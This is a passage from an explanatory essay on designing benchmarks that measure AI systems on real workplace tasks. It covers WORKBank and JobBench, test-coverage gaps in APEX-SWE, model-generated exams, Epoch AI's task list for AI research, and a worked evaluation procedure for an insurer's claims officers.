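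Yang and colleagues limit their objection to consumer tasks. For work, they say, wages multiplied by hours often give a more direct estimate of value. That is reasonable for comparing occupations, but their objection also applies within a job, because a wage is the price of an average hour and doesn't show which hours matter most. An insurer pays a claims officer the same for an hour of filing as for an hour spent persuading an angry customer not to sue.

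Asking managers what they would pay for each task would involve the same guesswork. It is better to keep hours as the main weight and set a separate minimum for tasks where one mistake is very expensive. The insurer might require a 95% acceptance rate on disputed claims before letting the AI settle any of them, whatever its overall score. An average can't enforce that minimum, because disputed claims take up only 10% of the hours and failing all of them would lower the AI's overall score by only two points.

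### WORKBank and JobBench

The most developed attempt to build a benchmark around workers' wishes starts from a survey called WORKBank. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) took computer-based tasks from O\*NET that people do at least monthly and showed them to workers in the matching occupations. The database covers 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations. Workers rated each task they knew by how much they would want an AI system to do it for them if it could do the whole task, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Entirely"). The survey first had them think about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

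Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but 4 or more for only 7%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and several workers said they wanted help organising their work but not creating it.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI specialists how well current systems could do each task. Combining the two ratings gives four groups:

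- Workers want to hand the task over and AI can do it, so it is a good candidate for deployment.
- AI can do it but workers don't want it to, so deployment may meet resistance.
- Workers want to hand it over but AI can't do it yet, so it is a good target for research.
- Workers don't want to hand it over and AI can't do it, so it is a low priority.

What workers wanted was only weakly correlated (0.17) with what AI could do. A benchmark of tasks that AI does well would therefore provide little information about the tasks people most want done.

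WORKBank has weaknesses as a source of weights. The survey collected at most about eight ratings per task. It ended in May 2025, so many tasks have probably since moved into the groups of tasks that AI can do. Shao and colleagues also warn that workers may not know what AI can do, or may hide their real views because they worry about surveillance or losing their jobs.

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned these wishes into a benchmark of 130 tasks in 35 occupations. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages, so money still influenced the choice. Within each occupation, they used only activities that workers wanted to hand over and that the researchers could turn into a digital test with clear criteria. Professionals recruited online then drafted the tasks, and AI helped expand them into full sets of files and instructions.

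Tasks for reporters show how this changes what a benchmark tests. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts against reference materials. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story from an already assembled packet of sources. In the reporter task on JobBench's website, the agent gets a set of files about lead in drinking water and has to work out which claims they support. It should notice that Connecticut's figures stop in 2019 and that a stricter federal limit isn't enforceable yet. It then has to produce a memo pitching the story, a workbook of data and a log of sources.

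Each JobBench task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. A chain earns points only if the agent meets every criterion in it, so an agent that reaches the right conclusion from the wrong data gets nothing for that chain. On the harder half of the tasks, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, compared with 83.0% on GDPval, but the two benchmarks grade so differently that the gap doesn't measure how much harder JobBench is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much stronger models since.

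JobBench is better as a test of one kind of work than as a guide to particular jobs. Its harder half has fewer than two tasks per occupation, so the occupation scores vary erratically. On tasks for human resources specialists, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 88% and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 56%. Li and colleagues also kept a task only if the agents' attempts together met more than 90% of its rubric. This removed tasks with faulty criteria, but it also removed work that no agent could do, so the benchmark can't show how much of that work there is. It also leaves out real-time collaboration.

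Li and colleagues present JobBench as a way to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Choosing tasks that workers want to give up may encourage developers to work on them. But an employer who learns that AI can do these tasks could either give staff more interesting work or employ fewer people.

### Stating what a test checks

Once designers have chosen the tasks, they still need to make sure the score measures the work that matters. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that every benchmark should come with a one-page record answering four questions:

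- What kind of work does the task represent?
- In what setting does the AI do it, including the materials, the tools, its role and the point in the workflow where it starts?
- What does it have to leave behind for the next person?
- Which parts of that does the score check?

To classify kinds of work, Hua and colleagues derived 18 activities from O\*NET. They left out occupations that need little preparation, used software to group 8,372 task statements by similarity into 108 clusters, and sorted those by hand into the 18 activities, which include analysis, inspection, record-keeping, advising and coordination. Each activity is narrower than an occupation but broader than a task, so an accountant and a nurse can share some of them. A table of figures might be the final product of an analysis or a step in an inspection, and the two need different checks.

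Comparing the answers to the last two questions shows what a test misses. In one task from Mercor's software benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automated tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded users with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, including one that uploaded five invented users and another that uploaded only the first row. All three passed every test, though a single extra check would have caught them.

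They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. For 13 of the tasks, an agent could lose or change some of the source data and still pass. The weak tests were mostly for tasks with long outputs. Ten of the 12 tasks with complete checks asked for a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 asked for a whole collection of records. A benchmark that checks long outputs less thoroughly than short ones will overstate how well AI handles the larger pieces of work in a job.

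Hua and colleagues distinguish these mistakes from deliberate limits. If the instructions or the benchmark's claims require something and the scoring leaves it out, the designers should fix the test or claim less. One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. In a real agency, someone would also have to approve the tool and file it, but GDPval's designers never claimed to test that. The score is still valid for what it covers, but it isn't evidence that AI can run a grants office.

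### Generating tests from O\*NET or writing a list for one job

Writing tests by hand for thousands of tasks is slow, so some researchers have language models do it. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) began with 2,058 core tasks from business, computing and management occupations. A model listed the tools and materials a fair exam for each task would need. They kept the tasks a model could do with only text and data and no other software, which left 149, or 7%.

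For each of these, a model wrote an exam in six steps: an overview, instructions, test materials, submission rules, an answer key and a program to mark the answers. Automatic checks then rejected exams that made no sense or whose answer key didn't get full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%. The researchers had developed the procedure with Claude, which probably raised Claude's success rate.

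A model might do better on exams it wrote itself, though this advantage wasn't consistent. On the 13 tasks for which all three models had written a valid exam, o3 averaged 43% on its own exams, while Claude and Gemini averaged 26% and 21% on o3's. But Claude did better on Gemini's exams than on its own.

A more serious problem is that a task can change when a model turns it into an exam. Models averaged 100% on scheduling classes but 24% on preparing work schedules and attendance records for a casino, although the two tasks sound similar. They also averaged 90% on identifying the training needs of funeral home staff, even though they had no staff to observe. Each result comes from a handful of exams at most, so it may reflect the exam more than the task.

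*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) added software tools and simulated users. It matched O\*NET tasks from nine occupations with tools an agent could call, and generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios. Some versions left key details out of the request, so the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. This is a simple way to test whether an AI notices missing information. The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Help from the simulated user made it better at completing the overall workflow but worse at individual tool calls.

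Kimi K2.5 generated these scenarios, was tested on them, and simulated the tools and the user. If it is wrong about how an insurance office works, the same mistake can appear in the question, the simulated office and the answer, and the test would not reveal it.

Generated tests also cannot be more precise than the O\*NET statements they are based on. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of AI researchers. The closest O\*NET occupation has 15 tasks, one of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything these researchers do. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, splitting a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. "Monitoring runs", for example, covers watching a model as it trains, catching problems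 and getting training back on course.

They rated each task from 0, where AI isn't used, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. They drew up the task list from published work and brainstorming, and they describe the ratings as quite subjective. They also point out that future AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks. For example, researchers write memos to share what they have learned with one another, but AI systems may have other ways to do this.

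Anthropic has since applied this approach to its own staff and published the results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company extracted about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records and Slack messages and sorted them into a tree with 542 branches. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale. By August Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but none of it had reached level 5.

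Taking tasks from work records is much better than brainstorming them, because the records include tasks nobody would think to mention. The weak point is having Claude rate its own contribution, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A list drawn from work records is a better starting point than O\*NET for an employer who wants to test one job. Models can then help write more test items, and people who do the job can check that they are realistic.

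### A procedure for one workplace

The insurance company could build its evaluation in seven steps.

1. **Observe how officers spend their time.** Researchers collect the officers' answers to randomly timed messages for several weeks.
2. **List the tasks.** The list should come from those answers and from work records, with O\*NET as a check for anything missing. Following Epoch AI's rule, "write reports" might become "summarise the evidence" and "recommend a payment", since AI may manage the summary long before the recommendation.
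3. **Sample real cases by time share.** The simplest way is to take whatever each officer was working on when a message arrived, because long tasks are then more likely to come up. Suppose an officer makes forty three-minute calls and spends four hours on one report. Sampling from a list of finished tasks would produce forty calls for every report, while sampling by moments would produce two reports for every call.
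4. **Keep the surrounding context.** The AI should get the request as the officer received it and access to the same folders, including the irrelevant and outdated files.
5. **Include other people.** The AI should be able to ask colleagues questions, and they should answer as they would for a new employee. Testers should record how many minutes this takes, since it is part of the AI's cost.
6. **Grade by acceptance.** The person who would normally receive the work decides whether to use it as it is, use it after corrections, or reject it. The Center for AI Safety used a similar standard for freelance projects. Some of the work should come from officers, and graders shouldn't know which.
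7. **Report the hours nobody tested.** If the tests cover a share *C* of working hours and the AI's work passes for a share *p* of those, its score for the whole job is somewhere between *C* × *p* and *C* × *p* + (1 − *C*).

If privacy rules prevented the insurer from testing phone calls, its tests would cover only the other three tasks, which take up 70% of the hours and contribute 46 points to the hours-weighted score. The AI's score for the whole job could be from 46%, if it failed every call, to 76%, if it handled them all well. Reporting that range is more honest than dividing 46 by 70 and reporting 66%, which assumes that the AI does as well on calls as on the other tasks, when in the invented results it does much worse.

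Rare tasks need more cases than their share of working time would give them. In a sample of 100 cases chosen by time share, only about ten would be disputed claims, so an acceptance rate of 20% on those claims would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 40 disputed claims, the margin would be about 12 points. The insurer can test the additional cases and still give disputed claims a weight of 10% in the total.

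### Whether the scores predict results at work

Even a carefully built evaluation might not predict what happens when people start using the AI. Hua and colleagues draw on validity theory, developed for educational tests, which requires separate evidence for each conclusion people draw from a test's scores, rather than treating the test itself as valid or invalid. For example, showing that a model writes acceptable claims reports doesn't show that it will save the claims department time.

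Employers have faced the same problem with job applicants. A work-sample test has an applicant do part of the job, such as repairing a machine or drafting a letter. Psychologists check these tests by comparing people's scores with their later job performance. Roth, Bobko and McFarland combined such studies in a 2005 meta-analysis, which Hua and colleagues cite in support of tests that sample the work directly.

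The hiring studies suggest two precautions. An employer who hires only the top scorers can't learn how the others would have done, so the test may look less useful than it is. For the same reason, an insurer would have to try the AI on some tasks where it scored badly. Managers who rate performance also shouldn't know the test scores, because the scores could influence their ratings.

Differences between people and AI also weaken the precedent. A person who can draft a good letter can usually also find the file and remember the client, but a model's abilities are less even. And a hiring study can follow hundreds of applicants, while an employer has only a few models to compare. The insurer can get more data by making a separate prediction for each task and each model.

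Suppose a report takes an officer 120 minutes to write by hand and 30 minutes to review if the AI writes it. If officers accept 70% of the AI's reports and redo the rest by hand, the average time should be 30 + 0.3 × 120, or 66 minutes. The GDPval time estimates use the same reasoning but also include the short time the model takes to run. Now suppose a disputed claim takes 240 minutes by hand and 60 to review. If officers accept 20% of the AI's work, the average would be 60 + 0.8 × 240, or 252 minutes, so the AI would make them slower.

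The insurer should write both predictions down, then randomly choose which cases officers handle with AI. If reports took about 66 minutes and disputed claims got slightly slower, the evaluation would have passed a real test. If reports took 110 minutes, the evaluation must have missed something, such as time spent explaining the case to the AI. Random assignment matters because firms tend to use AI where they expect it to help most, as Lee (2026) points out in *Position*. Lee also stresses that a forecast has to specify the outcome, the level (a worker, a team or a whole industry) and the period. A score that predicts minutes per report next month may not predict the number of claims officers in five years.

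The insurer should also compare its evaluation with cheaper alternatives. If a general benchmark index predicted the time savings just as well, the insurer could stop paying for its own tests. Hua and colleagues accept simple ability tests for forecasting when those tests have a proven record in the field. For most office jobs, nobody has yet made this comparison.

### Cost, confidentiality and jobs that change

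Most of the cost is people's time. Running a model on the harder half of JobBench cost between $32 and $210, depending on the model. If the insurer had two people grade each of 100 cases, and each grading took an hour, as in GDPval, one model would need 200 hours of grading, or five weeks of one person's work.

AI graders are far cheaper than human graders. Li and colleagues cut the cost of grading a full run from about $40 to $2 by using a smaller model, whose scores stayed within 0.7 points of the larger one's. But this shows only that two AI graders agree, and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge graded far more generously than people did. The insurer could use an AI grader for routine comparisons if people regrade a sample whenever a new model arrives.

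Real cases also contain private information. Half of the files in JobBench's harder tasks come from public records and the rest are synthetic, which protects privacy but loses some of the disorder of a real office. For LifeVal, people wrote tasks from their own lives, replaced identifying details with invented ones, and agreed to share de-identified ChatGPT conversations. An employer can keep its cases private by running the tests on its own systems and releasing only the scores, but then outsiders can't check the items. Having an independent auditor inspect a sample of them would be a reasonable compromise. Workers need protection too, and they will give more honest answers about their time, including idle time, if their managers see only averages.

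The hardest problem is that jobs change while researchers are measuring them. Lee notes that firms may redesign roles around new bottlenecks, and Anthropic's figures suggest how much can change in six months. Suppose the claims officers start using the AI for reports. A year later, reports take 20% of their hours instead of 50%, disputed claims take 20% instead of 10%, and a new task, checking the AI's reports, takes another 20%. If the AI does this checking acceptably only 30% of the time and its other results haven't changed, its hours-weighted score falls from 58% to 45%.

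The AI is no worse than before. It has taken over work it was good at, so the officers now spend more of their remaining hours on work it does badly. An employer who looked only at the new score might think the tool was failing. To avoid this, the insurer should keep one set of cases and weights fixed to track the AI's improvement, and draw a new sample each year to measure how well it fits the current job.
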